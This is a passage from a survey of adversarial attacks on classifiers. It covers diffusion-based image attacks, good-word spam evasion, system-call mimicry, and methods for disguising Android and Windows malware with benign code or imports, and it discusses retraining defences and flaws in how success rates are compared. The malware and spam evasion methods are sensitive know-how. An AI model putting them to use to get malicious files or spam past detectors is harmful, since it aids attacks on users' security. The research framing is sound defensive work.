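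Because the pictures have no original, nobody knows their correct labels in advance. Song and colleagues showed each picture to five people online, who could also say that it showed nothing recognisable, and took the majority answer. The search had already made the classifier misclassify every picture in the test, so the success rate is the share of pictures that people assigned to the intended class.

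Targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded 85.2% of the time on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 91.1% on CelebA (faces, labelled by gender). Mądry and colleagues had published the MNIST network, and the best public norm-bounded attack on it had succeeded only 10.4% of the time.

Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, with success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%. The stronger classifier is proven to be fooled on at most 5.8% of digits by ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. The results are consistent with this proof, which covers only small changes to existing pictures, because the attack generates new ones. The digit 1 was the hardest to attack, with success rates of 48.3% and 57.3%, because people often rejected the generated pictures.

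### Redrawing a photograph with a diffusion model

Diffusion models have largely replaced this kind of generator. During training, a diffusion model takes an image z₀, adds noise to it, and learns to predict the noise:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise

As t increases, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0. When it is 0.64, for example, zₜ is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Stable Diffusion, which most of these attacks use, does this in the latent space of an autoencoder, so z₀ is a compressed version of the image. A text prompt guides the denoising.

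The usual denoising procedure for these attacks, DDIM, adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. An attacker can therefore run it approximately backwards to find starting noise that reproduces a given photograph, and then change that noise slightly. Chen, Li and colleagues' Adversarial Content Attack, or ACA, works this way:

1. *Invert the image.* A captioning model describes the photograph. DDIM runs backwards for 50 steps, turning the compressed image z₀ into a noisy latent z_T, and the attack records every latent along the way.
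2. *Correct the errors.* Stable Diffusion normally exaggerates the effect of the prompt by combining 7.5 times the noise predicted with the caption and −6.5 times the noise predicted with an empty prompt. This also magnifies the small errors from inversion. ACA therefore adjusts the numerical representation of the empty prompt at each step until denoising follows the recorded path back to the photograph.
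3. *Move the latent.* The attack adds a change δ to z_T, denoises the result and shows it to the classifier. It then updates δ to raise the classifier's loss, while a small penalty discourages the new picture from moving away from the original. No entry of δ may exceed 0.1 in size.
4. *Decode.* After ten updates, the attack denoises z_T + δ one last time, turns the result into pixels and brings any out-of-range values back.

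Step 3 is projected gradient descent with momentum, applied to a latent instead of an image. Each update moves every value by at most 0.04, so a value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit of 0.1 on the third update. The values in z_T look roughly like noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a change of 0.1 is small.

The difficult part is the gradient. By the chain rule, the effect of z_T on the loss is a product with one factor for every denoising step:

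∂L/∂z_T = ∂L/∂z₀ · ∂z₀/∂z₁ · … · ∂z_{T−1}/∂z_T

Each factor requires a backward pass through the denoising network, and the attack would run out of memory if it stored all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues instead use a shortcut they call the skip gradient. They rearrange the noising formula to give z₀ = (z_T − √(1 − ᾱ_T) · noise) / √ᾱ_T and treat the noise as fixed, so the derivative of z₀ with respect to z_T is 1/√ᾱ_T, or about 14.58.

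The number 14.58 does not affect the attack, because ACA divides the gradient by its own size and then keeps only the signs of the running total. In effect, the attack finds which way each value of the finished latent should move to raise the loss, and moves the matching value of the noisy latent that way. It does not account for how the denoising network responds to the change.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested ACA and several older attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the share of images that each model misclassified when the attacker had full access to that model. ViT-B is a transformer, and the other two are convolutional networks.

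| Attack | What it changes | MobileNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 12.1% | 7.0% | 8.9% |
| Inversion and decoding only | Almost nothing | 13.5% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| ADef | Shape | 56.6% | 55.7% | 81.5% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Hue and saturation | 90.8% | 88.0% | 78.4% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours of segments | 93.2% | 91.4% | 81.0% |
| cAdv | Colour | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
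| tAdv | Texture | 99.9% | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| ACA | Shape, colour and texture | 93.1% | 88.3% | 87.7% |

The second row shows that redrawing the photographs causes almost no errors by itself, so ACA's success comes from moving the latent. In this white-box test, ACA did worse than cAdv and tAdv on all three models. It was designed mainly for transfer, where it did better. It also took about 125 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 0.4 seconds for ADef and 19 for cAdv. ACA sometimes altered the main subject of the picture, perhaps because the automatic caption had described it badly.

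### Other ways to steer the denoising

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) sorts diffusion attacks on image classifiers into four families and credits DiffAttack, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, as the first. Like ACA, DiffAttack inverts a photograph and perturbs its latent. But it inverts only five of 20 steps, because early denoising steps set the layout and later ones add detail. In one comparison, inverting ten steps distorted the pictures much more.

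DiffAttack adds two terms to its loss, both based on attention maps inside Stable Diffusion, and sets no hard limit on changes to the latent. The first term uses maps that link words in the prompt to regions of the image. It spreads the attention for the object's name evenly over the image, in the hope that an image that misleads the diffusion model will also mislead other models. The second term uses maps that link regions of the image to one another, and keeps them close to the original image's maps to preserve its structure.

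The optimiser also imposes an informal limit. Its 30 updates, with a step size of 0.01, usually keep each latent value within about 0.3 of where it started.

DiffAttack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images from 92.7% to 3.7%, and that of Inception-v3 from 80.5% to 13.9%. The norm-bounded attacks in the same test reduced both networks' accuracy to almost zero. Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that 100% white-box success is hard to reach with DiffAttack and other unrestricted attacks.

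*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) starts from random noise and attacks the image during denoising instead of changing only the starting point. After each denoising step, it runs projected gradient descent on the partly denoised image, within an ℓ2 budget that shrinks as the noise does. The next denoising step removes the parts of the change that look least natural.

The attack uses a mask to keep the main object close to a reference photograph. The mask gives each pixel a weight m between 0 and 1, based on Grad-CAM, a method for finding the regions that most influence a classifier's answer. The next picture is m times a noisy copy of the photograph plus 1 − m times the attacked picture. Where m is 0.9, the attacked picture contributes only a tenth of the next one, so most of the changes end up in the background. Without a reference photograph, the same method generates an image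 from scratch.

An ordinary ImageNet classifier had 0% accuracy on the resulting images, and three adversarially trained ones had 0.2% to 0.6%. Those three had 29.2% to 38.1% accuracy under norm-bounded attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the three most robust models seem to have kept 10% to 12% accuracy. The published table labels these figures as attack success rates, but they make sense only as accuracy, and the column beside them gives the models' known accuracy under a norm-bounded attack.

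ACA's loss combines two aims, fooling the classifier and resembling the original image. These conflict, because the easiest way to fool a classifier is to stop resembling the original. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the aims into two stages. Its method, APA, is named after the practice of tuning image generators to human preferences, though here the preferences are an attacker's.

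The first stage trains a small set of extra weights in Stable Diffusion to reproduce the photograph even when its latent changes. The second stage moves the latent as ACA does, with a limit of 0.4 instead of 0.1. At each of the last ten denoising steps, it also adjusts the predicted noise to raise the classifier's loss. It averages gradients over pictures from several stages of denoising to avoid relying too heavily on one surrogate.

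Two versions of APA change the latent. One uses the skip gradient, while the other computes the full gradient by storing only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the rest. Their white-box success rates on ResNet-50 were 99.6% and 99.7%, so using the skip gradient made almost no difference here, although the second version also used fewer denoising steps. On ViT-B the skip gradient did slightly better, with 99.2% against 98.4%. A third version changes the representation of the text prompt instead. It reached 99.5% on ResNet-50 and produced pictures much closer to the originals.

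All of these attacks use the model's gradients. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) needs only the model's scores. After each denoising step, it estimates the gradient from a limited number of queries and changes the latent by at most ε. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, need even less. Their attack, AdvDiffEdit, learns only whether the model's answer is still correct, and it works as follows:

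1. Add random noise to the compressed photograph, up to a chosen fraction t of the full noising schedule.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the finished picture in a single step, and show this estimate to the target. Try up to 50 random noises until one causes an error.
3. Make small random changes to that noise, keeping any that bring the estimate closer to the original while still causing the error.
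4. Denoise fully and query the target again. If the error has disappeared, repeat from the new picture with a smaller t. If step 2 found nothing, try a larger t.

The single-step estimate saves a lot of computation because the attack does not have to denoise every candidate fully. But full denoising can undo the error, so the attack may need several passes. It starts with t = 0.3 and counts an image as a failure if t would have to exceed 0.6. With about 1,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 96.8% of images against a ResNet-50. Boundary Attack, an older method that changes pixels and also sees only the classifier's decisions, reached 93.0% with 20,000 queries.

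### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

These attacks have no norm limit on the pixels, but several do limit the size of a latent change:

| Attack | What limits the change |
| --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues | A penalty on latent numbers that move more than ε from a random starting point |
| ACA | No latent value may move more than 0.1 |
| APA | No value of the starting latent may move more than 0.4, with further changes during denoising |
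| AdvDiffuser | An ℓ2 limit at each denoising step |
| Score-based attack | A limit of ε on each change to the latent |
| DiffAttack | No hard limit, but few inverted steps and a penalty on changes in structure |
| AdvDiffEdit | At most 60% of the noising schedule |

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the limit set for it. Wang and Cullina tested AdvDiffEdit with different limits on t, without the refinement in step 3. It succeeded on 5.6% of images with a limit of 0.3, 35.5% with 0.4, 75.4% with 0.5 and 97.3% with 0.6. A rival attack with a success rate of 80% would look better than AdvDiffEdit at the first three limits and worse at the last. To compare two attacks fairly, an experimenter has to test both at the same limit or show how each one's success rate changes as its limit increases.

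Limits on latent changes can't be compared directly across attacks, even when they use the same norm. APA and ACA both cap the largest change to a Stable Diffusion latent, and APA's cap is four times as large. Yet when both attacked a ResNet-50, the skip-gradient version of APA changed the images less, with an average LPIPS distance from the original of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for ACA. APA's first stage changes the generator, so the same latent change has a smaller effect on the picture. *SCA* (2024), another attack that inverts the image first, reports that even small latent changes can alter a picture greatly.

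The cap of 0.4 also has little practical effect, because APA makes ten updates of 0.04 and so cannot move any value further than that. The cap does not apply to APA's adjustments during denoising. ACA, by contrast, can reach its own limit after three updates.

Jiang and colleagues tested APA without its adjustments during denoising or its averaging of gradients, which left an attack much like ACA but with the larger cap and the retrained generator. This version still succeeded against ResNet-50 on 96.8% of images, compared with 88.3% for ACA, so much of APA's white-box advantage seems to come from the cap, the generator or both. Running ACA with a cap of 0.4 would help to separate their effects.

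Converting every attack's budget into a single image distance would make comparisons easier, but the result depends on which distance is chosen. Chen, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of AdvDiffuser and of two geometry-aware attacks, which search for the smallest norm budget that works. At similar success rates, AdvDiffuser made smaller changes as measured by LPIPS and SSIM, but not by ℓ∞.

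The papers also define success differently. Song and colleagues report 88.8% against one of the certified classifiers, which is the share of pictures that people assigned to the intended class. The search had already ensured that the classifier got every picture wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues report 88.3% for ACA on ResNet-50, which is the share of pictures that the classifier got wrong, including the roughly 7% it would have misclassified without an attack. Nobody checked whether these pictures still showed the original object. If ACA turns a strawberry into something else and the classifier names the new object correctly, the attack still counts as a success. A larger latent budget allows more such cases, so part of any increase in the success rate may come from pictures whose correct label has changed.

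## Tests on malware detectors and spam filters using benign material

People have to judge whether a recoloured or redrawn photograph still shows the same object. Malware and spam, which are content-constrained in the sense given earlier, have a plainer test: they must still do their job. Changing the harmful part risks breaking it, so attackers usually leave it alone and add harmless material around it. The budget then counts what they add, in words, bytes or functions. (In this field "benign" often just means harmless, as opposed to malicious.)

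### Mimicry and good words

An intrusion detection system checks a computer for signs of a break-in. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studied one called pH, which monitors system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. In essence, pH learns which sequences of six consecutive calls occur in normal use and treats unfamiliar sequences as suspicious.

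In a mimicry attack, the attacker pads a harmful sequence of system calls with calls that have no effect, until every run of six calls looks familiar. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as padding. To search for an attack, they compared the set of all sequences that raise no alarm with the set of all padded versions of the harmful sequence. A perfect mimicry attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap, which their program could check in less than a second.

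The detector would have accepted no version of the first attack the researchers tried, because three of its calls never occurred in normal use. They replaced it with a sequence that did similar harm, and their program spread the eight harmful calls through a sequence of about 135. A related detector accepted the result. However, they never ran it as a working attack, and they tested only one application on one system.

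Spammers were already doing something similar with words. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, described adding words typical of legitimate email as one of the most common ways to get past a filter, and measured how many words it takes. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up a weight for each word and block the message if the total is above a threshold. In the first, a naive Bayes filter, the weight of a word w is:

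log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ]

A word found in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate email has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4, so adding it makes a message look more legitimate. The second filter, a maximum entropy model, learns its weights by fitting the labels directly.

Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message was 1 above the threshold. A list of words with weights that sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The length of the list depends on how the spammer finds the words:

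| Source of the added words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random dictionary words | Makes spam easier to detect | Makes spam easier to detect |
| Common English words | 898 or more | 845 or more |
| Words much commoner in ordinary text than in spam | 112 or more | 149 or more |
| Test messages, keeping the first good words found | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
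| Test messages, keeping the best words found | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

Random words backfired because spammers had used them so much that they had become a sign of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites these results as evidence that adding random or common words doesn't work against naive Bayes filters. The first two rows support this, but the third attack works with about 110 words and also needs no access to the filter.

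The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to fool with test messages. It relied heavily on a few words, and its best "good word" provided 63% of the shift needed to get the median message through, compared with 13% for the naive Bayes filter's best word.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes a later study in which adding or substituting words greatly reduced filters' accuracy, but disguising the existing words had little effect.

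### From a feature vector back to a working file

The features of a program are harder to change than the words in a spam email. A malware detector first converts a file z into a list of features x = φ(z), such as which permissions an app requests. The possible lists make up the *feature space*, and the actual files make up the *problem space*. An attacker working in feature space can search for a list that the detector labels harmless, but then has to build a program with those features, and such a program may not exist. For example, the attacker can easily change "sends text messages" from 1 to 0 in the list, but a fraudulent app that makes money by sending texts would earn nothing if it stopped sending them.

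Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that an attack on real objects has to state:

- *Available transformations*: what the attacker can add, remove or edit.
- *Preserved semantics*: what the object must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means passing a set of tests.
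- *Plausibility*: whether a person inspecting the object would take it for a real one.
- *Robustness to preprocessing*: whether the change survives ordinary cleaning, such as the removal of unused code.

The attacker then looks for a permitted sequence of transformations T that minimises:

f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η)

Here f is positive when the detector labels the file malicious and negative when it labels it harmless. δ is the change the attacker wants, and η contains the side-effect features that come with it because the file must keep working. Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 3, and the attacker adds a function with a weight of −4. On its own, the function would lower the score to −1, and the app would pass. But if the function needs supporting code with a weight of 2, the score is 1 and the detector still catches the app.

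Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real file can exist only if one exists in feature space. A thorough feature-space attack therefore gives an upper limit on how often real files could evade the detector. If the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, as with the pixels of an image, then an attack in feature space also implies one on the real file, but programs rarely allow this.

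The difficulty also arises with text when a filter uses numerical features instead of individual words. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes a "magic word" attack that finds a change in the features that helps the attacker, then looks for words that produce it.

### Transplanting code from harmless apps

Pierazzi and colleagues applied their framework to Android malware. Their attack takes fragments of code from harmless apps, along with the supporting code they need, and inserts them where the malware will never execute them. Using real code helps keep the modified app plausible, and the original code stays in place. The attack measures each fragment's side effects in advance and adds the fragments that most reduce the detector's score.

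The dataset had about 170,000 apps, and the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The attack targeted DREBIN, a linear detector, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that the attacker has to add more features. Both detectors misclassified 100% of the successfully modified apps. Sec-SVM also detected fewer of the 5,952 unmodified malware samples in the test set, 4,108 compared with 5,330 for DREBIN.

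The 100% excludes apps that caused errors in the transplanting software. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these errors to bugs in a research tool. They checked the remaining apps by installing and starting them on a simulated phone. They acknowledge that this check could not cover every path through an app.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue that such checks have inflated published success rates. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can start normally after its harmful function has stopped working. They also found that transplanting whole fragments often prevents the modified app from being built. Their own attack makes smaller changes, and they compare how the original and modified apps behave when run.

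Leaving out failed builds is reasonable in a test of whether a detector has a blind spot, but it overstates what an attacker could achieve with the same tool, because an attacker can't use an app that fails to build.

### Trading evasion against size

Windows program files have places where extra bytes do not affect what the program does. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, filled such places with content from harmless programs. Their attack solves:

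minimise over s: f(x ⊕ s) + λ · C(s), with at most T queries

Here s lists how much to take from each piece of harmless content, and x ⊕ s is the malware x with that content added. The detector's score for "malicious" is f, and C(s) is the number of added bytes. The weight λ sets how much each added byte counts against the attack. If λ is one-millionth, for example, adding another 100,000 bytes helps only if it lowers the score by more than 0.1.

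The attack needs only the detector's output. It keeps the best of a group of candidates, mixes and alters them, and tries again. In one version, which adds the content as new sections of the file, raising the price of size had this effect on two detectors:

| Price of size | Decision-tree detector: malware detected | Content added | Neural network: malware detected | Content added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
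| No attack | 95% | None | 69% | None |
| Low | 14% | 1,227 KB | 4% | 935 KB |
| Medium | 22% | 643 KB | 10% | 487 KB |
| High | 57% | 356 KB | 39% | 359 KB |

(The attacks used 500 malware samples. The first row comes from the larger collection from which these were drawn.)

Adding random bytes reduced detection only slightly, so the harmless content matters. Hiding the detector's score and showing attackers only the verdict did little to stop the attack, as the decision-tree detector still caught only 21% of the malware and the neural network 4%. Compressing the whole program with a well-known tool, a common way to hide malware, did not help attackers because it changed both detectors' scores for malware only slightly. Harmless programs looked more malicious once compressed, perhaps because most compressed files in the training data were malicious.

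Even when size is heavily penalised, the attack adds several hundred kilobytes, which is large compared with the number of words added in the spam attacks. Demetrio and colleagues also note that the attack cannot fool a detector that runs the program and monitors its behaviour, because the added bytes never change that behaviour.

### Choosing what to add

The 2026 studies concentrate on choosing the benign material. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, tried to make malware pass for a particular kind of software, such as office tools or multimedia programs. They worked with imports, the list of operating-system functions that a Windows program declares it will use. Their attack trains a generative network to choose imports typical of the target category, and it can add imports but never remove them. The detector still caught this share of the malware:

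| Imports added | Chosen by the network | Most common in the category | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Without any additions, it caught 87.5%. The network's results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports.

With 20 imports chosen by the network, 99% of the samples that evaded detection landed in the intended category. The attack always picks the category that the malware already resembles most, so this figure does not by itself show precise control. Even with random imports, 84% of the few samples that evaded detection landed in the intended category. The study did not test whether malware can pass for a kind of software it does not resemble.

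*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) trains a reusable policy for evading Android detectors instead of solving a new problem for each file. Given an app's current features, the policy selects whether to transplant another fragment or submit the app to the detector. Training rewards evasion and penalises added fragments and failed submissions. The attacker trains the policy on a surrogate detector and sees only verdicts from the target.

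Over 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, the policy evaded detection for 78.8% of malware samples within 20 submissions. With the same fragments, the best earlier attack, adapted from Pierazzi and colleagues, reached 65.2%, and choosing fragments and submission times at random reached 59.4%. Most of the success therefore comes from having a good stock of benign fragments, and the learned policy adds about 19 percentage points over random choice.

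McFadden and colleagues calculated these results in feature space from the recorded effects of each fragment. The rates depend on the assumption that every transplant would produce a working app, which Scano and colleagues dispute.

### Retraining and other defences

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found against good words was to retrain the filter often. Before retraining, attacks based on test messages cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. After retraining on messages that contained the added words, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, or slightly more. But Lowd and Meek apparently tested the retrained filters with the word lists found against the old ones, so the result shows that overused good words stop working, but not how quickly a spammer could find new ones. They say they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster.

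A filter can also be designed to prevent good-word attacks. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) does not allow negative weights, so adding words, however many, can never make a message look less like spam. However, the filter can no longer treat anything in a message as evidence that it is legitimate, and the spammer can still rewrite the incriminating part.

Such a filter is also vulnerable to the opposite attack, in which someone adds suspicious material to a harmless file. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, made harmless programs that detectors flagged as malware, and found this as effective as disguising malware. The false alarms can block legitimate software and make people trust their antivirus product less.

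The most detailed test of retraining comes from McFadden and colleagues, who applied adversarial training, the method described earlier for image classifiers, to seven malware detectors. In each of 15 rounds, they attacked the current detector and added the successful examples to its training data. They then attacked the finished detectors with full access to them. The greedy attack is the one adapted from Pierazzi and colleagues, which always adds the fragment that helps most:

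| Attack used in training | Success of the learned attack | Success of the greedy attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on the learned attack protected the detectors better against both attacks, probably because its examples were more varied. The greedy attack tends to reuse the same few fragments.

Hardening made the detectors somewhat worse at ordinary malware detection. In the first month of testing, it lowered their average F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. F1 combines how much malware a detector catches with how often its alarms are correct. The drop varied widely between detectors. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost only 1.5 points, whereas Sec-SVM lost nearly 18. After hardening, the random forest resisted the learned attack 98% of the time.

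The protection also depended on the attacker using fragments that had been used in the hardening. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with only half of the benign fragments. The learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the fragments. The detectors had apparently learned to discount particular fragments without becoming much better at recognising malware underneath added code. This is a serious weakness because a real attacker can collect new fragments from any app store.

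Detectors need regular updates because both malware and ordinary software change. Monthly updates with newly labelled apps raised the average F1 over three years from 26.7 to 49.8, but the learned attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Including fresh adversarial examples in each update kept F1 at 49.0 and reduced the attack's success rate to 0.6%. The attacker kept a fixed policy while the detectors changed, so the 0.6% has the same limitation as the 2005 spam result.

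### Commercial scanners and real attackers

Researchers often test commercial products through VirusTotal, an online service that runs an uploaded file through about 70 malware scanners. Demetrio and colleagues uploaded 200 malware samples. On average, 46.6 scanners detected the originals and 34.5 detected the versions with added benign content. Adding random bytes instead reduced the average to 40.8, so nearly half the drop did not depend on the content being benign.

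They also reported results for nine leading products separately. One detected 93.5% of the original samples, 85.5% with random bytes and 30.5% with benign content. Another's detection rate fell from 85% to 46% with random bytes and to 43.5% with benign content. Some products evidently miss malware because of the benign content, while others miss it after almost any change to the file.

Dautartas and colleagues found a larger drop after adding 50 imports, from 48.7 scanners detecting the malware to 22.3, but they tested only ten files. They did not upload versions with random imports, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from rebuilding the files. Scano and colleagues also roughly halved the number of detections in tests on Android apps. None of these figures shows that the malware would go undetected on a protected computer, where security software may also monitor what the program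 does.

Researchers modified the files in these tests, so the results show that commercial scanners are vulnerable but not how often criminals exploit this. Evidence about real attackers is much better for spam, because by 2004 spammers had added words to their messages so heavily that filters had learned to distrust random ones. Malware writers do disguise their files, but the method Demetrio and colleagues describe as widespread is compressing or encrypting the whole program.

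Some evidence also suggests that attackers build in workarounds for defences that have become common. The ready-made attack script that Wagner and Soto picked more or less at random already included steps to escape a widely used form of confinement. They expected mimicry to become similarly routine if detectors like pH became popular.

The number of test messages an attacker must send probably matters too. Lowd and Meek estimated that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to obtain a word list that gets 10 million emails past a filter. For a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts, even sending 10,000 might take more effort than the attack is worth.

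## Measurements of transfer between models

An attacker who cannot send thousands of test messages to a spam filter can build a message that fools a different model and hope it also fools the filter. McFadden and colleagues did something similar with malware, training their attack on one detector and submitting apps to another. Most measurements of transfer come from image classification, where the attacker usually gets one attempt per image and no feedback from the target.

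### The standard experiment

The experimenter builds adversarial examples on a surrogate model and tests them on several target models, which gives one success rate per target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran this experiment under common settings for more than a hundred attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, usually with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The norm-bounded attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, four times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet.

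The targets included seven ordinary models, three of them convolutional networks and four transformers. Another five had defences. One of these was adversarially trained, three clean the image before classifying it, and one classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote. The table gives average success rates, calculated from the rates for each target:

| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | Seven other ordinary models | Five defended models |
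| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 49.2% | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| The same in ten steps | 99.6% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| DIM (random resizing and padding) | 98.7% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| Admix | 100.0% | 61.1% | 41.7% |
| OPS (many random transformations) | 99.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| DiffAttack (not norm-bounded) | 92.3% | 45.2% | 43.6% |

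Taking ten steps instead of one roughly doubles success on the surrogate but makes transfer worse, because the extra steps fit the image to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. Adding momentum, which bases each step on a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one, raises transfer above the one-step level. The later attacks in the table add random changes to the image while computing the gradient, so that the result does not depend on one exact version of the image.

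The published averages include results on the surrogate, which inflates the scores of the weaker attacks most. The success rates also count every misclassification, including errors that the target would have made without an attack. Nearly every attack built on ResNet-50 scored around 40% on the adversarially trained target, even those that hardly transferred to any other model, so the target would probably have made most of these errors anyway.

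Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that many papers compare new attacks with weak baselines. VMI-FGSM, an early method that smooths the gradient, averaged 52.7% in their test, while two later methods averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Some papers also compare an attack that transforms the image with only those attacks that don't, although an attacker could easily combine the two approaches. Other results depend on details such as which version of a network's weights the experimenter downloads, or whether the attack still works after the image has been saved as an ordinary file. Attacks also differ in how much computation they need, because many of the stronger ones compute several gradients at every step.

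### Mixing in other images to compute the gradient

Admix uses a second photograph, but only while it is working out how to change the first. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, add a faint copy of an image x′ from another class to the current image xₜ, and average the gradient over several such mixtures:

ḡ = average over x′ and i of ∇L( γᵢ · (xₜ + η · x′), y )

The label y is still that of the original photograph. The mixing strength η is 0.2, and γᵢ multiplies the mixture's brightness by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or 1/16. If a pixel is 0.6 in the photograph and 0.5 in the second image, it is 0.7, 0.35 and so on in the mixtures. With three second images and five brightness levels, each step uses 15 gradients.

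The attack then discards the mixtures, adds ḡ to its running total, and moves every value of the unmixed image xₜ by 1.6/255 in the direction of the total's sign. Ten steps can move a value by at most 16/255, so the final example stays inside the norm ball.

Admix examples are therefore ordinary norm-bounded examples. The second photograph influences the direction of the noise, but none of its content ends up in the picture, so Admix's success rates are not evidence that pasted or blended benign content transfers.

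Adding the second image improves transfer. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack with momentum alone fooled Inception-v4 43.6% of the time. Using the five brightness levels without a second image raised this to 69.4%, and Admix, which uses both, reached 82.6%. Mixing thus accounts for about a third of the improvement. The mixing proportions matter, because when Wang, He and colleagues tried mixup, a common training method that blends images and their labels, success on the surrogate fell to 71.8% and transfer barely changed.

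Their explanation is that faintly overlaying an image from another class moves the original image closer to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, and that gradients computed there point in a more accurate direction. To test this, they replaced the overlay with a patch pasted from another image, which does not necessarily move the image closer to a boundary. The resulting attack transferred much less well than Admix. This is consistent with their explanation but does not confirm it, because they did not measure the distance to the boundary.

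Xiaosen Wang, who was first author of that paper, later gave a different account with a new co-author. In *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability*, Wang and Yin (2023) argue that whether an adversarial example transfers depends on where it ends up. They trained two simple models to sort points in a plane into three classes, and the models learned similar but not identical boundaries. A class I point pushed just across the boundary into class II could fool the first model while the second still placed it in class I. A class I point pushed close to the boundary between classes II and III was misclassified by both. In this toy problem, Admix pushed points towards that region because it mixed in examples from both of the other classes.

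On this account a mixing strength of 0.2 is too cautious, but stronger mixing normally corrupts the gradient. For a mixture x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, the mixup loss is:

λ · L(x̃, y₁) + (1 − λ) · L(x̃, y₂)

The second term concerns the label of x₂ and is irrelevant to an attack on x₁. Wang and Yin's attack, MIST, uses only the first term to update x₁ and only the second to update x₂. This allows λ to vary between 0.2 and 0.8. MIST also shifts the second image by a random amount and averages over 30 mixtures. Across eight surrogates, it transferred 87.9% of the time on average, compared with 69.7% for Admix. The final images again stay within 16/255.

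Results for the separate parts of MIST only partly support the boundary explanation. Attacks transferred from a ResNet-18 to a vision transformer (ViT) succeeded 22.1% of the time with momentum alone, 27.5% with Admix's mixing but not its brightness levels, and 42.1% with MIST's separated gradients. Adding a random shift of the second image raised success to 61.7%. This shift has no obvious connection with where class boundaries meet, so much of the benefit may come from averaging over more varied images.

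Targeted attacks transfer less well. Clean Feature Mixup, by Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, does its mixing inside the surrogate. The method first runs a batch of unaltered images through the network and stores their features at the deeper layers. During the attack, randomly chosen layers replace the current features f with:

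f′ = (1 − α) ⊙ f + α ⊙ f_clean

Here α is a random weight for each feature channel. If f_clean comes from the image under attack, it shifts the network's prediction back towards the correct class. If it comes from another image, it usually shifts the prediction towards a third class. The noise has to produce the target label despite this interference, so changing a few features that matter only to the surrogate is not enough.

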